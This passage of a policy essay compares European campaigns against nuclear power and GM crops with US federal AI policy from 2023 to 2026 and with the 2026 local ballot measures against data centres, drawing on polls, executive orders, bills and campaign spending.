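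Public worry seems to have eased. In 2010, 66% of Europeans told EU pollsters that GM ingredients in food worried them. In 2019, 27% chose GM ingredients when asked to pick their concerns from a list, though the two questions differ too much for an exact comparison. European farm organisations also wanted the change, as Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports.

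This time the voting rules favoured supporters of the relaxed rules. By the final stage, the governments had already agreed on a text, and opponents in Parliament needed an absolute majority of all its members to amend or reject it. Seed Today's *European Parliament clears path for new genomic techniques regulation* reports that they did not get one, so the relaxed rules went through in 2026. In 1999, by contrast, the crops stayed out unless a majority could be assembled. Even so, the older type of GM crop gained nothing from the reform, nearly thirty years after the first protests.

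### Stopping things and building them

Both campaigns succeeded when the issue was very prominent and someone, whether a Green candidate or a supermarket, stood to gain from taking the public's side. Both also asked governments to stop something. The campaign against modified crops needed only inaction from Brussels. Germany needed a new law to end nuclear power, but that law largely restored an exit that an earlier government had already negotiated.

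Critics of public pressure often say that it can only block proposals, and there are good reasons to expect this. People who dislike a project for different reasons can all vote against it, but they have to agree on details to create an alternative. A project also usually needs many approvals, and its opponents have to stop only one. If a power line needs ten permits and has an independent 90% chance of getting each, it has only a 35% chance of getting all ten. Residents who fight a data centre have the same advantage, while the nuclear freeze needed both Moscow and Washington to agree.

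In her June 2011 speech, Merkel said that Germany needed well over 800 kilometres of new transmission lines to replace nuclear power with renewables. It had finished fewer than 100, because local people resisted the routes and planning a line often took more than ten years. She complained that people could not demand the fastest possible exit from nuclear power and then keep protesting against the lines it required.

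Yet Germany exceeded Merkel's target of at least 35% renewable electricity by 2020, reaching about 45%. A law from 2000 had guaranteed a price to anyone who fed renewable power into the grid, which gave farmers, households and a new industry an income to defend. The SPD and the Greens, who passed the law, believed in it. Public concern helped put them in office, but their conviction and the guaranteed income probably contributed more to the growth of renewable power.

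A campaign that can block a product can also use that power to bargain for new rules. In 1999, the five governments made labelling and tracing rules their condition for considering new approvals, and the EU wrote those rules within about four years. But such rules still need officials to design them and inspectors to enforce them, and unconvinced officials have more opportunities to do that work badly than to ignore a simple ban.

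### Effective concern and good policy

Many experts think both decisions were mistakes. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal replaced much of the lost nuclear power, and that this cost Germany billions of euros a year, mainly through deaths from air pollution. The Los Angeles Times' review of Merkel's memoirs, *A much-maligned German chancellor punches back, in understated Merkel style* (2024), calls the nuclear exit her real blunder. Supporters answer that the exit removed a small chance of an enormous disaster, limited the amount of radioactive waste and gave investors in renewables some certainty. On GM crops, critics of the restrictions point to higher yields and lower pesticide use elsewhere, while supporters worry about herbicide use, patents and the power of a few seed companies. Whether the decisions were right is a separate question from whether public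 concern changed policy, so a campaign's success is not evidence that it was right.

The German exit also went ahead after the public opinion that had produced it changed. In an ARD poll in April 2023, the month the last three reactors closed, 59% of Germans said that closing them was wrong and 34% said that it was right. By then the Greens were back in government, and the operators had spent years preparing to shut down.

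## US federal AI policy, 2023 to 2026

American opinion on AI in 2026 resembled German opinion on nuclear power in the autumn of 2010. About two-thirds of the public wanted stricter rules than the government was offering, but few seemed likely to change their vote over the issue. US federal AI policy still changed direction several times between 2023 and 2026, for different reasons each time.

### What the polls asked

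The best polls on AI regulation are in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked almost the same people the same questions in the spring and summer. Navigator Research, which published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is a polling project aligned with the Democrats. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) covers a poll that Ipsos ran for Reuters. The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), is a think tank that favours regulation.

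| Poll | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July** | 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, too much 8% |
| **Navigator Research, October** | Americans nationwide | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | More 66%, less 12% |
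| **Reuters/Ipsos, October** | Registered voters | Has the Trump administration taken AI's risks seriously enough? | Not enough or not at all 57% |
| **AI Policy Institute, June** | 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels | Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |

Question wording affects measured support for federal AI oversight. When the AI Policy Institute asked about oversight in eight ways, support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards. The mandatory-standards question described the standards as preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, and the only alternative it offered was no regulation.

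The institute also asked people whether they agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk that Congress should address, and 84% did. That figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, a smaller majority, 62%, feared that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the results.

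In the Annenberg summer survey, most Democrats (80%) and most Republicans (58%) said the government had done too little. But neither party has won voters' trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll from September, Labow reports, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 24% thought Kamala Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI regulation, the highest share for any of the eight policy areas it asked about. Americans who are worried about AI have no obvious party to switch to, unlike Germans who were angry about nuclear power, who could vote for the Greens.

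### A majority with other priorities

Navigator also asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, and 21% chose AI. Since 66% wanted more regulation of AI, at least 45% wanted more regulation but did not choose AI as one of their five issues. A member of Congress who opposes AI rules but satisfies those people on prices and health care will probably keep their votes.

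The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise for any issue that year. By October, about as many people chose AI as chose crime or taxes, but far more, 61%, chose the cost of living.

A list reminds people of issues they might not have thought of, so it is an imperfect measure of salience. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) gives no list and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The category for advances in computers and technology never rose above 1% between April and October 2026. This question misses some concern about AI, because someone who considers it the country's second-biggest problem will usually name something else. The two results suggest that many more people came to regard AI as important during 2026, but that hardly anyone yet put it first.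 In the last week of October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran.

### What officials believed

Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler, Kevin Wei and Baobao Zhang surveyed local US officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulation grew between the two surveys. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. They were uneasy about AI early on, though mostly about dangers much smaller than losing control of it. Local officials don't write federal law, but their answers are a useful baseline.

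Segerie counted the members of Congress who had spoken publicly about human-level AI or loss of control. If that number keeps growing at the rate he found, it will reach half of Congress about 15 months after his count. Growth will probably slow before then, because the most interested members likely spoke first. Members can also talk about a danger without believing in it.

A House subcommittee's discussion with AI executives and academics in April 2026 shows some of the range of views. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Most of the other worries members raised were more ordinary, such as pornographic images made with someone's likeness, government data that staff typed into chatbots, and models that might refuse on moral grounds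 to help soldiers kill. Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, asked how a district could attract AI companies.

Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, thought AI could have disastrous consequences but had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible safeguards. Convincing individual members of a risk does not remove the points in the process where others can block legislation.

The people with the most power to stop a measure, including Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson, were less worried. Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

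### A convinced White House, 2023 to 2025

Joe Biden, Trump's predecessor, took the risks more seriously. In October 2023 he ordered companies training the largest AI models to notify the government and share their safety test results. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and heard cloned voices, and was impressed and alarmed. Polls already showed public concern about AI, but few voters treated it as a priority, so Biden more likely issued the order because he and his advisers believed the risks were serious than because the public was concerned.

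Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, now lists the order as defunct. Campaigners who had persuaded the Biden administration had to start again with officials who had no obligation to them. Public concern had not fallen, but too few voters cared enough about AI for the repeal to hurt Trump politically.

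### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed its version of the budget law that later cut the clean-energy credits. It included a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Technology companies had complained about the cost of following different rules in every state. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause so that states that regulated AI would lose access to some federal broadband money. This change made the clause fit the rules of budget reconciliation.

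Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, along with children's safety groups. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to preserve her state's 2024 law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a weaker, five-year version, but she abandoned the deal the next day and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the clause. On 1 July the Senate deleted it by 99 votes to 1.

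Senators opposed the moratorium less strongly than the lopsided result suggests. Cruz himself voted to delete it once he saw it would lose. The arguments that decided the vote concerned children, artists and the powers of the states, not catastrophic risk.

Whether the vote counts against the strong version of the campaigners' argument depends on the risk. Few of the 99 senators had said they were convinced that people could lose control of AI, yet their vote preserved the state laws on that danger. But many were probably sincere about protecting children. Public opinion seems to have influenced the Senate mainly through governors and attorneys general, most of whom face election in their own states and did not want to give up power. They were also defending the status quo, which made their task easier, as it had for Europe's opponents of genetically modified crops.

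### The order against state laws, December 2025

Republican leaders tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December 2025. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, threatened to withhold broadband money from states with such laws, and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules.

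David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, and technology investors had pushed for the order. Trump argued that companies could not be expected to seek approval from fifty states. The public had little to do with the order. In an AI Policy Institute poll six months later, only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states regulate it until Congress acted, and another 20% would let them do so indefinitely.

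Trump then put at least part of the unpopular policy that had failed in the Senate into an executive order. He could act alone and was in his second term, whereas senators had to vote in public and many planned to run again. But an executive order cannot repeal state laws, so he still needed the courts or Congress to override them. The order also exempted child-safety laws from the proposed federal override. Child safety had been one of the most effective arguments against the policy in July, so the White House may have been trying to avoid another fight with parents.

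### Claude Mythos Preview and the order of June 2026

Less than six months later, Trump signed an order that moved policy in the opposite direction. *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026) describes it as a return to the safety review he had scrapped 17 months earlier, and *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls it a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach.

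The cause is easier to trace than for most policies. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, links the plans to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Soon afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting and warned them that the model seemed able to find security flaws in software used around the world.

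Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but cancelled the event because he feared that the order would weaken America's lead over China. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from industry leaders and from Sacks, who had left his post by then (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a revised order in private on 2 June.

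The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a review with the following steps:

- Several agencies design a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and which models qualify.
- A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
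- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The review covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that resisted human control, would fall outside it unless the model was also good at hacking. Voters' fears were much broader. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers. If the White House had designed the order to please voters, the order would probably have addressed jobs.

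The Annenberg surveys are a better test because they were conducted before and after these events. The first ended on 20 March, before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the second began on 16 June, two weeks after Trump signed the order. The share who thought the government had done too little rose by only 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.2), and the share who expected AI to harm the country fell slightly. Opinion therefore hardly changed during three months in which policy changed a good deal. A similar majority had also wanted more regulation in December, when Trump attacked the states' laws, so the existence of that majority cannot explain why he changed course.

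The June order therefore resulted largely from officials' alarm, and voters appear to have had very little influence on it. The campaigners can reasonably say that convincing a few people at the Treasury and the security agencies achieved in about eight weeks what years of polling had not.

### How much elite persuasion achieved

But a working model that could break into software convinced those officials. Campaigners had warned about dangerous AI for years without producing such an order, so the episode is stronger evidence that a focusing event inside government can change policy than that briefings can. Earlier warnings may have helped by teaching officials what to look for, though no published account confirms this.

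The officials were also convinced of a fairly specific risk, that Mythos could find security flaws. Governments have long experience of cyberattacks, and a treasury secretary does not need a theory about advanced AI to worry about the banks. Officials could accept this risk without believing that a later model might escape human control. Trump's dismissal of the wider danger in September, more than three months after he signed the order, suggests that he had not come to believe in it.

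Industry also limited what the persuaded officials got. The original proposal gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final order gave it 30. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, nevertheless describes the May draft as nearly identical to the final order, so the rest of the text may have changed little. Trump seems to have settled between his security officials and the technology executives. Segerie describes a president as roughly the average of his advisers, which fits Trump's behaviour here better than it fit Reagan's.

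The biggest concession is that the review is voluntary. The order expressly rules out using the review to create a licensing requirement. If the NSA found that a model was dangerous, the order would give it no power to stop the release. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) emphasises this gap. In an AI Policy Institute poll eight days later, voters preferred a required review to a voluntary one by almost three to one.

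By contrast, the law firm Ropes & Gray argues in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order, though voluntary in form, builds substantial government machinery. By October, Conner was calling the result de facto licensing. Companies can find a voluntary scheme hard to refuse if they want government contracts or fear retaliation. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that officials could use the vague rules on covered models and trusted partners against companies they disliked.

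Outsiders cannot easily judge which description is right. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that the detailed framework was finished, but the official who confirmed this would not describe its contents, and the framework was still unpublished in October. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that companies cannot know what would qualify them as trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the tests and that the government's standards institute publish the criteria.

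If developers hold back models until the NSA has examined them, the order has changed their conduct and ranks near the top of the scale of policy effects, even though no law requires the review. But the order could disappear as quickly as Biden's did. The small group of officials who created the review could drop it, and voters might not find out because the framework is secret.

### The September accord

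Voters are a more plausible influence on the accord that the White House reached with AI companies in September. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported on 22 September that 73% of Americans worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump met AI executives at the White House a week later, five weeks before the midterm elections. In Navigator's polls, the share of respondents who put AI in their top five issues almost doubled between August and October.

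Trump had called the danger a hoax that month, so he seems to have responded to public concern without being convinced, although he may also have wanted to help companies that preferred promises to laws. The concession was small, because the accord did not specify what would happen if the companies broke it. It also did not win many people over. In November, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes.

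### California's two bills

California is a useful comparison because Scott Wiener sponsored two bills there that went to the same governor, Gavin Newsom. The first, SB 1047, would have required companies to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. It would also have let the state sue companies whose models caused a disaster. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

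In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models and might miss dangerous smaller ones. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

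Newsom said both times that he accepted the risk was real, so a change of belief does not explain why he signed the second bill. The experts' report may have convinced him that these rules were sensible, but SB 53 also required much less of the companies, and Anthropic endorsed it. Even with a convinced sponsor, a legislature willing to act and a governor who said he took the danger seriously, California got a law only after the sponsor dropped the parts that industry disliked most.

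### The bills before Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have been convinced of the risk for longer than most of their colleagues. In September 2023 they proposed a federal body to license advanced AI models. Two years later they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models for dangers such as loss of control. Unlike Trump's order, it would make participation compulsory. Developers could not release a covered model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

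In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The bill is one of several serious attempts to regulate frontier AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main safety bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

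A company that warns about AI's dangers can still disagree with campaigners about how much power the government needs. Convincing legislators of the risk does not settle that disagreement, and a legislator who wants to act but has little time may choose the text that industry has already accepted.

None of the serious bills had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers and decide which bills reach a vote, but Trump can still veto them, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

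## Data centres and the US elections of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, people in parts of ten states voted on local ballot measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers in which companies train and run AI models. The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 40 of 41 measures, according to figures from the election website Ballotpedia cited in *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), which lists the places and results. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, ran a separate tracker and counted 47 measures, of which the same side won 46. The one defeat in both counts was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

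Few of the results were close. In Lundry's count the median share for restriction was about 77%. But the measures drew only about 260,000 votes in total, and the places that held them were not typical, because a town that is happy with its data centre has no reason to petition for a measure. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reported in September that citizens' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 measures Ballotpedia then knew of.

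Opposition is common elsewhere too. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

### What the measures bind anyone to do

Montminy divides the year's 50 measures, including six from before November and three due in December, into four groups.

| Type of measure | Number in 2026 | What it does |
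|---|---|---|
| **Bans and moratoriums** | 24 | Stops local officials approving data centres, permanently or for 180 days to a year |
| **Advisory questions** | 10 | Tells officials what residents want, but binds nobody |
| **Votes on specific projects** | 9 | Upholds or overturns a rezoning, a bond or a development agreement for one site |
| **Approval and zoning rules** | 7 | Adds a condition, such as a public vote or a financial guarantee |

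Many of the bans apply only to data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average use of 20,000 American homes. The largest projects would draw far more. Meta plans a data centre of up to 1,400 megawatts in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people. According to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), Piqua's voters approved an outright ban. They also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's project.

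Some bans will be hard for a later council to undo. Edgewater, Florida, wrote its ban into the city charter. Monterey Park, California, adopted its ban in June with 88% of the vote, and only another public vote can lift it (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

Other votes had less effect. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, overturned four rezonings with about 80% of the vote, but the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the first referendum of this kind in April. Its voters restricted future data centres by about two to one, but the city already had a large project that Trump supported (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*).

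Local votes matter because most states have few rules of their own on data centres. In Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026), Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, says that only local governments can really turn a project down. But states can take that power away. Denton, Texas, voted to ban fracking for oil and gas in 2014, and the state legislature overrode the ban within months.

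No state held a statewide vote on data centres in 2026. Campaigners in Ohio wanted a constitutional amendment banning data centres above 25 megawatts, but they missed the July deadline for collecting 413,487 signatures and now hope to get it on the ballot in 2027. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on the largest new data centres. Legislators in more than a dozen other states considered limits.

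### Why residents objected

Electricity bills seem to have mattered most to voters. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes higher electricity prices as their main concern about data centres, and Lundry concludes that people were voting about their bills, not the technology. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also emphasises utility costs, along with pollution. Trapnell adds water and land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators.

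In *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*, Levy (2026) describes conservative ranchers and farmers joining left-leaning environmental groups in objecting to data centres over drought, pollution and the loss of farmland. In New Mexico, farmers worried about their water rights, and an environmental group challenged the drilling of wells for a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building.

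It is harder to tell how much people were voting against AI itself. Lundry found that the restricting side averaged 76% on the 38 measures that mentioned data centres and 64% on the nine that didn't. Mentioning data centres clearly had some effect, but it could have reminded voters of their electricity bills as easily as of AI. The two groups of measures also proposed different things. A better test would ask people whether they would accept an aluminium smelter that used as much power and water as a data centre. Those who would accept the smelter but not the data centre probably object to something about AI or the companies behind it.

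### How Texas paused its permits and resumed them

The clearest record of an official changing course comes from Texas. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had courted data centres for years (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). In 2015 he signed a law exempting large ones from sales tax for 20 years. In November 2025, at an event with Google executives, he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development".

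Abbott was up for re-election in 2026, and rural communities had begun to resist new projects. At a campaign stop on 30 June he proposed banning AI data centres from rural neighbourhoods and ending the tax break. In August he ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection, and stopped large new ones from powering up. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits for data centre projects until other agencies had studied their effects on water and the grid. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes the order as the latest in a series of escalating steps before the election.

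The regulator did not fully comply. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, reports that two watchdog groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. In 14, the regulator had only fast-tracked an application or assigned an engineer to it, but in 11 it had approved a project's stormwater plans. Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause covered approvals, not processing, and that the regulator had approved nothing. But the regulator later suspended 17 construction approvals, so it had evidently approved some projects.

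Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted that he would end the pause the day after the election. He ended it on 13 November, ten days after the vote and 53 days after the permit order. His office said the grid operator had finished gathering information, and he had always presented the pause as temporary. But permits resumed before the public could see the operator's findings, which were not due to be published until 10 December. One of the first new permits went to a gas power plant for a data centre that SpaceX wants to build.

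Abbott seems to have complied with public concern without being persuaded by it. He acted while voters could still punish him and ended the pause soon after that threat had passed. He might have kept it for longer if he had won, and he might sincerely have wanted to know more about water and the grid. Nothing he said suggests that he had come to see AI itself as dangerous.

Trump did not change his position. In August, while politicians of both parties were distancing themselves from data centres, he said that he "would absolutely want it" if he were a mayor or governor. He cannot run for president again, so he was under less electoral pressure than Abbott, although his party still had seats to lose.

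### The industry's money

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the candidates, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The total comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

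Two competing networks each have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets significant funding from Anthropic.

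Leading the Future's most expensive competitive race in November was for the Senate in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. That was equal to almost half of the roughly $10 million the network spent on the general election, most of which went to safe seats, according to WIRED. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

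Spending on safe seats makes a super PAC's record look better than it is. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which boasted of supporting the winner in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. White found that AI super PACs also backed the winners in safe races, but most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

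In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI network, including the pro-regulation one, lost. A candidate's party therefore seems to have mattered more than which network paid for the advertisements.

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and defeated him in Ohio. Brown's victory is also weak evidence about the power of AI money, because the industry that spent $64 million trying to keep him out of the Senate was cryptocurrency.

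### Alex Bores in New York

The most expensive fight over AI policy took place in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary in effect decides who holds it. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million on his behalf. Their combined spending equals 29% of the AI super PACs' total for all 68 seats.

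Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future, which had opposed Bores, could count this as a success. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI law may see the result the same way and decide not to sponsor it, to avoid becoming the next target.

But Bores had nearly twice as much super PAC money behind him as against him, so the industry did not simply outspend him. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted AI rules did not have to choose Bores. The result is poor evidence that voters disliked regulation. It also gives little support to the idea that campaigners can win a seat for an ally by spending money.

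### Backlash or a good year for Democrats

The case that data centres decided the election relies heavily on one exit poll, in which 56% of voters told NBC News that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their choice of candidate for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports a figure of over half, but American networks have usually shared their exit polling, so this is probably the same result. CBS adds that data centres were not the most crucial issue.

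The question combines AI with data centres, and respondents can name as many major factors as they like. When NBC asked voters in October for the single most important issue facing the country, only 3% chose AI data centres. Both results can be accurate. Suppose 560 of 1,000 voters call data centres a major factor, but 530 of them would have voted the same way anyway. If the other 30 switch from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin changes by six percentage points, enough to decide a close race.

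Other evidence suggests that the issue helped Democrats. Democrats who campaigned against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Aronoff (2026) argues in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* that the issue played a part in a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a Hart Research poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. However, Climate Power, an advocacy group, released the poll, and voters can trust a party more on an issue without changing their vote over it.

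The other explanation is that Democrats would have won most of these races anyway. Exit polls reported by CBS News (2026) suggest that economic discontent, which had helped Trump in 2024, hurt his party in 2026. Most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area but still voted Republican. *Reason* notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not.

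That last comparison has at least two other explanations. Reason suggests that once candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, Democrats gained little by bringing them up. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to campaign on the issue. Abbott's defeat is also ambiguous. Voters may have punished him for the data centres he had invited to Texas, doubted that his pause would last, or wanted to vote against Trump's party.

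The ballot measures are much better evidence of a backlash than the candidate races, because voters could judge data centres separately from other issues. A good year for Democrats cannot easily explain a median of 77%. Trump's unpopularity and the cost of living probably explain most of the candidate results, with data centres making some difference in close races. These explanations overlap, since a voter who blamed a data centre for a higher electricity bill was also voting about the cost of living.

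### From building sites to dangerous models

None of the local measures regulates AI models. A company that cannot build in Piqua can still train the same model elsewhere without testing it.

If enough places refuse, though, companies may have less computing power and develop AI more slowly. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. A 6,400-megawatt site under construction in Texas is mostly for Anthropic. But restrictions can stop short of a ban, and companies can build abroad or pay more to satisfy local people. Slower construction would give governments more time to regulate dangerous models, but it would not give them any more reason to do so.

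The winners' plans mostly concern data centres themselves. Hinojosa wants a moratorium until the legislature passes laws to require union labour, forbid secrecy agreements, protect households from higher power and water costs, end subsidies and give communities a say over sites. Since the election she has reassured companies that she does not hate data centres, only "the way they are taking advantage of Texas". She takes office on 19 January 2027 and can then replace Abbott's orders. Ending the tax exemption would take a law, which 23 of the 31 state senators already support, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee.

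*AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (Levy, 2026) reports that analysts also expect tougher rules in other states. In Washington, Senator Edward Markey has promised many subpoenas for technology executives. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt an "early tremor" of a larger political reaction against AI. So far the effects are on the political agenda, and Congress has still not passed Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to require testing of the most powerful AI models.

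The industry has not given up on elections either. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The industry could now offer to accept tougher rules on water and power while still resisting rules on models. Politicians could accept that bargain and still tell voters they had stood up to the AI companies.

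### What the votes mean for the strong version

On data centres, the strong version of the campaigners' argument fails. Wilmington's council approved a rezoning, and residents reversed it without first having to persuade the councillors. Although Abbott had long taken the opposite side from voters on the issue, he did what they wanted, if only for a few weeks and with gaps in enforcement. But like the European campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, these votes were mostly about stopping something.

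A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that nobody doubts a data centre uses electricity or that its generators make noise. Abbott and his opponents agreed that these effects existed and disagreed about whether the benefits justified them, whereas many officials think that losing control of AI is an imaginary danger. Residents can also see a data centre being built and check their electricity bills, but they have no comparable way to notice that a model has become more dangerous.

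That reply limits what the elections can show about catastrophic risk, but they still count against the claim that officials must be convinced of a risk before they act. Abbott needed only to think that enough Texans would vote on the issue. The new Congress is a test of whether public pressure over data centres also affects policy on AI models. Brown and Andrews both won after attacking their opponents over data centres, and both can vote on compulsory testing of models if a bill reaches the Senate floor.

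## AI campaigns: briefing officials or mobilising voters

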